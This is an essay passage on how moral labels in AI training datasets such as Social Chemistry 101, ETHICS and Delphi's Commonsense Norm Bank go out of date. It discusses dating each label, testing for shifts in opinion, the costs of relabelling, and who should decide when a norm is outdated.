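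Six out of 25 is a larger share than the 9 per cent without attachments in the other study. The two teams may have counted different documents, and 25 datasets are too few to give a precise rate. Raters disagreed on 32 per cent of their scores in the training round and 7 per cent in the last, but the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better instructions and how much from the raters' experience.

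Archivists call data reliable if they are "capable of standing for the facts" to which they attest. Three raters disagreed about whether one dataset's creators had explained how the data would stay reliable when reused. One gave full marks because the dataset had a DOI and a maintenance plan, one gave partial marks for the plan, and one gave none. Bhardwaj and colleagues sided with the third. A maintained website keeps the files available, but the labels in them can still become false over time.

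### Three dates for one label

A datasheet, like a version number, covers the whole dataset. But moral labels can go out of date one at a time, so creators would have to date each label.

Even a single label can need three dates:

- The source date is when someone wrote the text or took the picture.
- The judgement date is when the annotators gave their verdict.
- The confirmation date is when someone last checked that the verdict still held.

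The source date and the judgement date can be decades apart. Suppose annotators in 2012 read a letter from 1968 in which a man describes smoking on a flight, and they label his behaviour "rude". Someone who sorted the dataset by the age of the letters might mistake this 2012 opinion for one from 1968, when airlines allowed smoking. The annotators also need to know the date of the letter, and the instructions should specify whether to judge the man by the manners of 1968 or 2012.

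A source date is enough to clarify some factual labels, but it does not fix a label that is a slur. ImageNet's pictures of George W. Bush under "president", for example, are correctly labelled for the years he held office, and the date of each photograph would make that clear.

A verdict may hold long after its confirmation date, but the date helps narrow down when a change happened. If annotators gave a verdict in 2012, a second panel confirmed it in 2017 and a comparable panel rejected it in 2024, opinion probably shifted after 2017. Without the 2017 check, the shift could have come at any time between 2012 and 2024. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a similar routine in data curation, where curators schedule reappraisals of their holdings to decide what is still worth keeping. Dataset creators could schedule checks of moral labels in the same way.

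Dataset creators can easily record the date of each labelling judgement if they do it at the time. Ciston notes that metadata can include who made something, when and how. A digital photograph normally carries the date it was taken, and crowdsourcing platforms generally log when each worker submits an answer. Creators can lose the submission dates when they combine several answers into one label and publish only the result.

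### A historical WordNet and a modern one

Pozzobon and colleagues asked researchers to record when they scored a text with Perspective API. This gives software-generated labels a judgement date.

Luccioni and colleagues describe a dataset as a sample of the world "frozen in time" at its creation, and they focus on changes in vocabulary. Technical methods exist for handling words whose meanings change, but they say that developers rarely build these into modern language models, which may learn from decades of text and from books of earlier centuries. To address this, they suggest, as mentioned earlier, keeping the present WordNet for historical research and making a newer one for current systems.

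The split would serve two groups with conflicting needs. A historian wants to see what WordNet's editors once recorded, including insults and "washwoman" as an occupation. Someone building an image dataset wants categories that are fit to use now. If the editors deleted old entries, they would help the dataset builder but remove evidence the historian needs.

But the split would date thousands of entries at once, even though most of them, such as "table", would belong in both versions. The modern version would also start to go out of date as soon as it was released, so the editors would eventually have to split it again. Dating individual entries would avoid this, because a user could search one database for the words in ordinary use in 1985 or in 2026. Someone would still have to decide when "chimneysweep" stopped being ordinary, and a single year would make a gradual change look sudden.

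A new WordNet also would not change the datasets that people built from the old one. ImageNet's history suggests that many developers would keep using the old version even after a better one appeared.

### What a dated label could look like

The record below is an invented entry for a dataset of everyday conduct. Its verdict was reasonable before face recognition tools were widely used.

| Field | Entry |
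|---|---|
| Description | "I posted a photograph of a stranger on my website." |
| Source date | 2006 |
| Judgement | Acceptable (four of five annotators) |
| Judgement date | March 2009 |
| Annotators | Panel 2: adults in the United States, recruited online |
| Instructions | Version 1.1: judge by present-day standards |
| Confirmation date | June 2014, by panel 5 |
| Status | Outdated since May 2025 |
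| Reason | Opinion changed; no sign of an error in 2009 |
| Replacement | Record 8812: "wrong", 16 of 20 annotators, panel 9 |

When an item is relabeled, the old verdict stays in the file and the new one gets its own record, with its own dates and annotators, so that historians can still consult the old verdict while developers use the new one. The instructions need a version number because rewording them can change the answers. If only version 2 told annotators to assume that the stranger had objected, the two verdicts would be about different acts.

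The status needs more than two possible values. A verdict that accurately recorded opinion in 2009 should be marked "outdated", and one that is wrong because a program swapped the labels should be marked "mistaken".

Dates would also make later reviews less work. If researchers learn that attitudes to photographing strangers have changed, they can recheck only the verdicts on that subject that nobody has confirmed since 2014. Without dates, they would have to recheck all of them, including those confirmed last year.

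### What the dates would cost

Storing the dates costs almost nothing, since ten characters for each of 10,000 verdicts take up about 100 kilobytes. Confirming the verdicts is more expensive. If five annotators each spent 20 seconds on every description, one full check would take about 278 hours and cost roughly $4,200 in wages at $15 an hour. A funded laboratory could afford this every few years, but a project whose grant has ended probably could not. Creators could check only the subjects on which they expect opinion to change, but they might miss unexpected changes elsewhere.

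Describing annotators also takes work. Gebru and colleagues concede that even one datasheet for a whole dataset always takes time, and that what creators disclose in it can expose their organisation to legal risk. Only about five NeurIPS papers described their annotators at all, so creators are unlikely to add a description beside every label. They can reduce the work by describing each panel once and giving its number in the record, as in the example. This also protects the annotators somewhat, because a colleague might recognise one of them from a full profile of five people and the month they worked, and then see how that person voted.

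Dated labels create some difficulties for users. When the status of individual labels changes, two teams may test their models on different sets of current labels, so they also need to cite the dataset's version number. Many training programs read only the text and label columns, and a derived dataset made from those two columns loses the dates.

Users could also take "confirmed in 2026" to mean that a verdict is right, when it means only that a particular panel still agreed with it. They could also wrongly assume that an old verdict needs replacing. If a developer discarded every label more than ten years old, the dataset would lose a sound verdict from 1950 that it is wrong to poison a neighbour's dog, but keep a label that an annotator entered last week by clicking the wrong button.

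Dates are least useful for labels that were wrong from the start, such as the slurs in Tiny Images. Marking a slur "2006, outdated" would wrongly suggest that it once properly described the person in the picture.

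## Finding and handling moral labels that have gone out of date

A moral label may look wrong today because it was wrong from the start, because a word has since changed its meaning, or because people have changed their minds about the conduct. Dataset creators need to know which happened before they decide how to fix the label.

### Bad labels, changed words and changed norms

A label was wrong from the start if informed people would have rejected it at the time. An example is "rape suspect" in Tiny Images, which a program attached to a picture without any evidence about the person shown. A verdict on an act can also be wrong from the start if a worker clicked the wrong button or misread the description.

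Words can change while opinions about what they describe stay much the same. American doctors and lawmakers once used "mental retardation" as a clinical term. It became an insult, and in 2010 Congress replaced it with "intellectual disability" in federal health, education and labour laws.

A moral label can also go out of date because a word in the example has changed meaning. In 2003, annotators who read "I still follow my ex-girlfriend" would have pictured a man walking behind her in the street. Annotators today may think he reads her posts on social media and call that harmless, though they too disapprove of stalking.

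When a norm changes, people still understand a description of an action the same way but judge the action differently. "I smacked my son for swearing at his teacher" means the same as it did in 1980, but in many countries fewer people would now call the smacking acceptable.

Creators can test whether a word's meaning has changed by spelling out what the first annotators understood ("I still walk behind my ex-girlfriend to see where she goes") and asking new annotators to judge that. If the new annotators agree with the original label, the word's meaning changed. If they still disagree, either the norm changed or the label was always wrong, and only evidence from the time, such as the first annotators' individual answers or an opinion poll from the same year, can show which. If the creators kept only the majority label, it may be impossible to tell.

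### Why ImageNet's critics came ten years late

Yang and colleagues blamed the slurs in ImageNet partly on the age of WordNet's vocabulary. Peng and colleagues think people probably already found those labels offensive in 2009, when ImageNet came out. ImageNet's builders tried to filter out slurs that year, which supports this view.

Peng and colleagues suggest, but do not test, three reasons for the delay. The public had become more worried about machine learning. Researchers could publish critical work more easily, partly because FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, started in 2018. Researchers had also come to expect more responsibility from dataset creators. The dates fit, but the public concern that is supposed to explain Crawford and Paglen's criticism of ImageNet was also partly a result of it.

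Both the use of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and people's standards changed. In 2010 the best program was 84.5 per cent accurate on LFW's easiest task, too poor for most commercial uses. By 2021 the best result was 99.9 per cent. Peng and colleagues used archived copies of LFW's website to trace who submitted results. Commercial systems produced 3 of the 38 results added before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

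LFW's creators originally promoted it as diverse, because earlier datasets mostly contained laboratory photographs. In 2019 they added a disclaimer that it was not diverse enough to verify the performance of a commercial system. The photographs were the same, but by then "diverse" also meant covering different demographic groups.

The number of complaints about a dataset is a poor measure of how outdated its moral labels are, because it also depends on how many people look at the labels and whether they gain anything by reporting a problem. If nobody has criticised a dataset, that may be because few people have read it carefully.

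### Who gave the verdicts, and when

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) is one of the largest datasets of moral verdicts. It contains 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit, the Dear Abby advice column and a set of short stories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." Workers also labelled the rules for moral judgement, legality, cultural pressure and how many people would probably agree.

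Forbes and colleagues limit the scope of their dataset to English-speaking cultures in North America. Of their 137 workers, 89 per cent identified as white and 94 per cent had spent at least ten years in the United States. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) report that the data were collected between November 2019 and May 2020, and warn that norms may have changed since.

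Some norms changed during those seven months. Forbes and colleagues give the example that it's good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost. By the spring of 2020, health authorities were advising people not to shake hands because of Covid-19. A worker could have approved of the handshake in November, called it reckless in April and approved of it again a few years later. Recording the month of each label would show such changes, which a single date of 2020 for the whole dataset would hide.

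The moral judgement labels in Social Chemistry are also easy to misread. Forbes and colleagues told workers to record the judgement expressed in the rule, even if they disagreed with it. New workers who followed those instructions in 2050 would still label "It's OK to smack a child" as "OK". Workers could express disagreement only through their estimate of how many people would agree with the rule.

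Those estimates are weak evidence of public opinion. Most rules had one annotator, though 50 workers each judged a set of 400. Galarnyk and colleagues measured the workers' agreement on that set with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got −0.032. Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone picks the same answer, so this doesn't prove that the workers' views were far apart, but it gives little reason to trust a single worker's guess.

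Researchers still rely on the guesses. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the agreement scores to divide Social Chemistry's situations into contested and consensus norms, and focuses on 4,678 contested ones. Some of the contested norms may since have become consensus, and some of the consensus norms may now be contested.

ETHICS, a set of tests that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, covers justice, duties, virtues, utilitarian reasoning and everyday morality. Crowd workers wrote the short everyday scenarios, and the longer ones come from Reddit. Hendrycks and colleagues chose everyday cases that would not divide people, leaving out subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. That reduces disagreement among annotators of the same period, but the labels can still go out of date if the consensus changes. Talat, Blix and colleagues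 (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem absurd in the next.

Scruples, which Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi also released in 2020, contains 32,000 accounts of real disputes from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In a second part, annotators read descriptions of two actions and chose the less ethical one. Such comparisons may stay accurate longer than verdicts on single actions. If people become stricter about lying to a friend and lying to an employer by the same amount, their judgment of which is worse stays the same.

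Talat and colleagues report that nearly all the annotators described in these datasets were white and lived in the United States. They also note that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population.

### One rule, five records

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined material from these three datasets and two others into the Commonsense Norm Bank. They used it to train Delphi, a model that outputs a moral judgment on any situation a user types in.

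| Source | What the label records | Records in the Norm Bank | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | The judgement in a worker's rule of thumb | 1,449,134 | 86.7% |
| Moral Stories | Whether an action in a short story follows or breaks a norm | 144,000 | 8.6% |
| Scruples | Which of two actions is less ethical | 28,296 | 1.7% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Whether an online post is offensive or lewd | 28,242 | 1.7% |
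| ETHICS (everyday morality only) | Whether an action is wrong | 20,948 | 1.3% |

Moral Stories started from Social Chemistry's norms, so about 95 per cent of the Norm Bank goes back to rules that a pool of 137 workers produced in about seven months. According to Talat and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues described the Norm Bank's scope in the first version of their paper as mainly English-speaking cultures of the United States in the 21st century, although most of that century was still in the future.

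Jiang and colleagues reused the judgements "as is" and made multiple records from them. For example, they paired the rule "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" with the answer "Yes, it's ok". A program then reversed the rule to "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" and paired it with "No, it's ok". In other records, an action is phrased as a question or the original situation is added. The Norm Bank has about five records for each rule in Social Chemistry, so if Forbes and colleagues corrected one rule, several outdated copies could remain.

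In the revised Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues moved the comparisons from Scruples to an appendix because Delphi was not meant for comparing actions. This change narrows the model's purpose but doesn't show whether the labels are out of date.

High test scores don't show that the labels are current. Delphi's answers matched the labels on 92.8 per cent of test examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, an earlier language model. But the test labels came from the same sources as the training labels, and the same copy of Delphi would get the same score on the same test in 2040, however much moral opinion had changed.

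### The dispute over Delphi

Talat and colleagues, responding to the first version of the Delphi paper, object to treating the majority moral opinion as the correct answer. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox had a single, measurable weight. Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality the same way.

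They argue that averaging moral opinions tends to reproduce whatever the majority thinks at the time. Their examples are past American acceptance of slavery and homophobia, and present hostility to Roma people in much of Europe. They expect future generations to judge some of today's views just as harshly.

More frequent relabelling would not satisfy these critics, because they think societies revise their ethics through disagreement and debate, so people must be able to contest a verdict. Someone who disagrees with Delphi has nobody to argue with. The crowd workers who supplied the judgements don't control how the model uses them, and a worker who has changed her mind since 2020 has no obvious way to withdraw her answer.

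Talat and colleagues also found that some of Delphi's judgements were not moral ones. Delphi output "It's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon. Labels like these go out of date when new evidence changes medical advice or a church revises a religious rule, rather than when moral norms change, and creators can look up the current advice or rule. They should separate these labels from moral ones before testing whether norms have changed.

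The two groups disagree most about whether Delphi only describes opinion. Talat and colleagues argue that "it's wrong" is a prescription whatever the developers intended. In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues maintain they wanted only to describe people's moral common sense and did not endorse particular judgements. Their team, which Talat and colleagues had criticised for consisting almost entirely of computer scientists, had also added a philosopher, Regina Rini.

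Jiang and colleagues base their method on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in the moral judgements of many people. By 1971 he had added that general principles of justice may override even widely held beliefs. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowd workers can share a prejudice, and they want future systems to combine collected judgements with such principles.

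This answers the objection about averages well, although Jiang and colleagues leave most of the work of adding principles to later research. It answers the objection about prescription less well. They included examples from the Social Bias Inference Corpus to reduce racist and sexist answers, which is a decision about what the model ought to say. They also cite, as a sign of Delphi's impact, other researchers' use of the model to steer software agents towards social norms and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Those systems would apply an outdated description of opinion as a rule.

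Still, Rawls's approach allows for change. Jiang and colleagues point out that developers could describe a different culture's morality by choosing different people's judgements. Developers could do the same for different periods if every label had a date.

### Testing whether verdicts have aged

Dataset creators can look for outdated moral labels by giving the old descriptions to new annotators and counting how often their verdicts differ from the original labels. Two panels recruited in the same week will also disagree on some descriptions, so creators need to measure that ordinary disagreement first.

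Suppose a lab collected ten answers for each description in 2016. It draws a random sample of 1,000 descriptions, splits the ten answers into two panels of five, and finds that the panels' majority verdicts differ on 80. It then draws a separate sample of 1,000 and compares the verdict of one 2016 panel with that of a new panel of five in 2026. These differ on 140. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of

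√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points. A 95 per cent range for the gap is about 3.3 to 8.7 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation. The range should be wider if many of the descriptions concern the same few subjects, because one change of opinion could then affect dozens of them.

The test shows that the panels' answers changed, but not which verdicts are outdated. The lab could expect about 80 differences in the second sample even if nobody had changed their mind. If it marked all 140 verdicts as outdated, more than half of those marks would probably be unjustified.

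Small panels cause much of the confusion between chance disagreement and real changes in opinion. If 60 per cent of the population finds an act acceptable, a majority on a panel of five will call it wrong 32 per cent of the time, and two such panels will disagree 43 per cent of the time even if opinion has not changed. If 95 per cent finds it acceptable, two panels will disagree only about 0.2 per cent of the time. A reversed verdict is therefore much stronger evidence of change when other evidence suggests that nearly everyone used to agree.

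The lab could ask a larger panel about the 140 doubtful descriptions, but it can't enlarge the 2016 panel. If four of five people called an act acceptable then, the estimate of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 18 points, however many people answer today. Creators who want to measure how labels age should collect many answers for at least some of their descriptions at the start.

Forbes and colleagues did this with their 400 rules. Suppose 35 of the 50 workers thought in 2020 that most people would agree with a rule, but only 20 of 50 comparable workers think so now. That is a drop of 30 percentage points with a standard error of 9.5, so it is unlikely to be chance. If opinion had not changed on any of the 400 rules, about one would still be expected to move by more than three standard errors. A drop from 35 workers to 30 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

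The new workers need to be demographically similar to the old ones. On these 400 rules, women and people in cities gave slightly higher estimates of agreement, so using a panel with more women could make it seem that society was moving towards consensus. Galarnyk and colleagues had to ask the dataset's creators for the workers' demographic details, because the public files don't include them.

Recruiting a comparable panel from a crowdsourcing site may also be harder than it was in 2020, because some workers may now get their answers from a language model. A model trained on older text could repeat older opinions and hide a real change in workers' views.

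Repeated opinion surveys avoid some of these problems. A polling organisation asks a fresh random sample the same question every few years, so it can show roughly when opinion changed and in which groups. But surveys cover only a few broad questions. A poll on smacking children in general, for example, may not show whether people accept it as a punishment for swearing.

### Could a language model replace the new panel?

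Asking a model to judge the old descriptions again would cost little money. Galarnyk and colleagues did something similar in August 2024, when they asked 11 models to estimate how many people would agree with each of the 400 rules. They compared the models' answers with the human ones on a five-step scale, where a distance of 0 means the same answer and 4 means opposite ends of the scale.

The results depended heavily on the prompt's format. On rules about Reddit confessions, GPT-3.5 Turbo was on average 1.73 steps from the most common human answer when it saw only the answer options. When a table explained the options, the distance fell to 0.61, but for Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.77 to 1.18. Changing the format moved the answers as much as a real shift in opinion might.

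The models also didn't represent the population. Nine of the 11 were closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those aged 30 to 39. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children. The models agreed with one another slightly more than the human annotators did, so a lab that used models to measure ordinary disagreement might underestimate it and therefore overestimate change.

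These models are two years old. Newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to check them against a current human panel. It would be safer to use models to pick out descriptions for people to judge again, such as those that mention photographs or smoking.

### Delete, relabel, date or keep several answers

Deletion is the right remedy for a slur used as a category, since the label has no legitimate use in a current system. Deletion works less well for verdicts on acts. A model trained without labelled examples about smacking children will still have learned something about it from other text, which may be older than the deleted labels. Panels also disagree more about contested subjects, so deletion would remove these more often than settled ones and leave a dataset that makes morality look more settled than it is.

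Relabelling suits developers who need a current answer, and it is the natural way to fix clear mistakes. If a word's meaning has changed, creators should rewrite the description before asking for a new verdict. They should wait to relabel after a change in norms until a second panel confirms the new verdict, preferably in a different year, because the change may be temporary. For example, a lab that relabelled handshakes as wrong in April 2020 would soon have had to change the labels back.

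Creators can also keep the old verdict, with its date, beside the new one, but a training program that ignores the dates will receive contradictory labels for the same description.

All three remedies usually leave one label for each date, which can exaggerate or hide a change in opinion. A majority label flips if support for an act falls from 52 to 48 per cent, but stays the same if support falls from 95 to 55 per cent. Storing the proportions would show the size of both changes.

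*Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) describes a dataset of about 2,200 pairs of images and actions that preserves such disagreement. Annotators chose among three verdicts, and the researchers put unanimous cases in one part of the dataset and cases with two competing verdicts in another. In a further 230 cases, about 10 per cent, each verdict got at least one vote. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) also favours keeping disagreement over treating one combined label as a community's whole view.

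Creators could also store separate answers for different populations, such as countries or age groups. If 50 people from each of four populations each judged 1,000 descriptions at 20 seconds per description, the work would take about 1,100 hours and cost roughly $17,000 in wages at $15 an hour. This is the best remedy for a dataset meant to describe opinion, but developers whose system must answer "acceptable" or "wrong" would still have to decide whose view to use.

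When a court overrules an earlier decision, it explains why, and the old judgement stays in the records. Lower courts then apply the new decision to similar cases. Dataset maintainers could similarly replace the verdicts on 40 related descriptions with one reasoned decision about publishing photographs of strangers. A language model that looks up stored cases before answering could follow the new decision immediately, while a model trained on the old verdicts would need further training.

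The hard part is deciding which cases are similar. A close-up of a stranger crying on a train raises different objections from a picture of a football crowd. Dataset creators also lack a hierarchy like the one that determines which courts may overrule others.

### Who may declare a norm outdated?

The creators of a dataset are in the best position to act because they know the labelling instructions, have each annotator's answers and control the official copy. But they are usually a small group, like the twelve graduate students from one department who reviewed ImageNet's labels for people. In the first Delphi paper, three of the researchers judged which of the model's answers were "approximately correct". According to Talat and colleagues, the approved answers included advice not to drink coffee during pregnancy, on which medical opinion is divided.

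A survey would stop a few researchers from presenting their own views as society's, and other people could repeat it. But the majority can turn against a minority. Suppose a dataset labels it wrong to refuse to rent a flat to a Roma family, and a new survey finds that most people in one country now consider the refusal acceptable. If the majority decides which labels are outdated, the dataset's creators would have to mark the label that protects the family as outdated.

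General principles, such as equal treatment, could prevent that. Jiang and colleagues see this as a reason to combine people's judgements with principles of justice. But people disagree about what the principles require, and experts may keep an old verdict after everyone else has good reason to abandon it. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice between universal and local standards to "collective social decisions", but do not say who would make them or how.

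Talat and colleagues would give more weight to debate, and a dataset could support this by letting people attach objections to a verdict. People who suffer under a norm may see its faults long before a survey shows any change. But an open process can favour whoever has the most time to argue, and the creators eventually have to release a usable version.

Much of this dispute arises because "outdated" has two meanings. It can mean that opinion has changed, which any competent team can test with a good sample, or that nobody should rely on the verdict any more, which is a moral decision. Creators should record the two separately, and whoever makes the moral decision should sign it, give reasons and allow others to challenge it. In the Roma example, creators could record that opinion in one country had shifted while still telling developers to treat the refusal as wrong.
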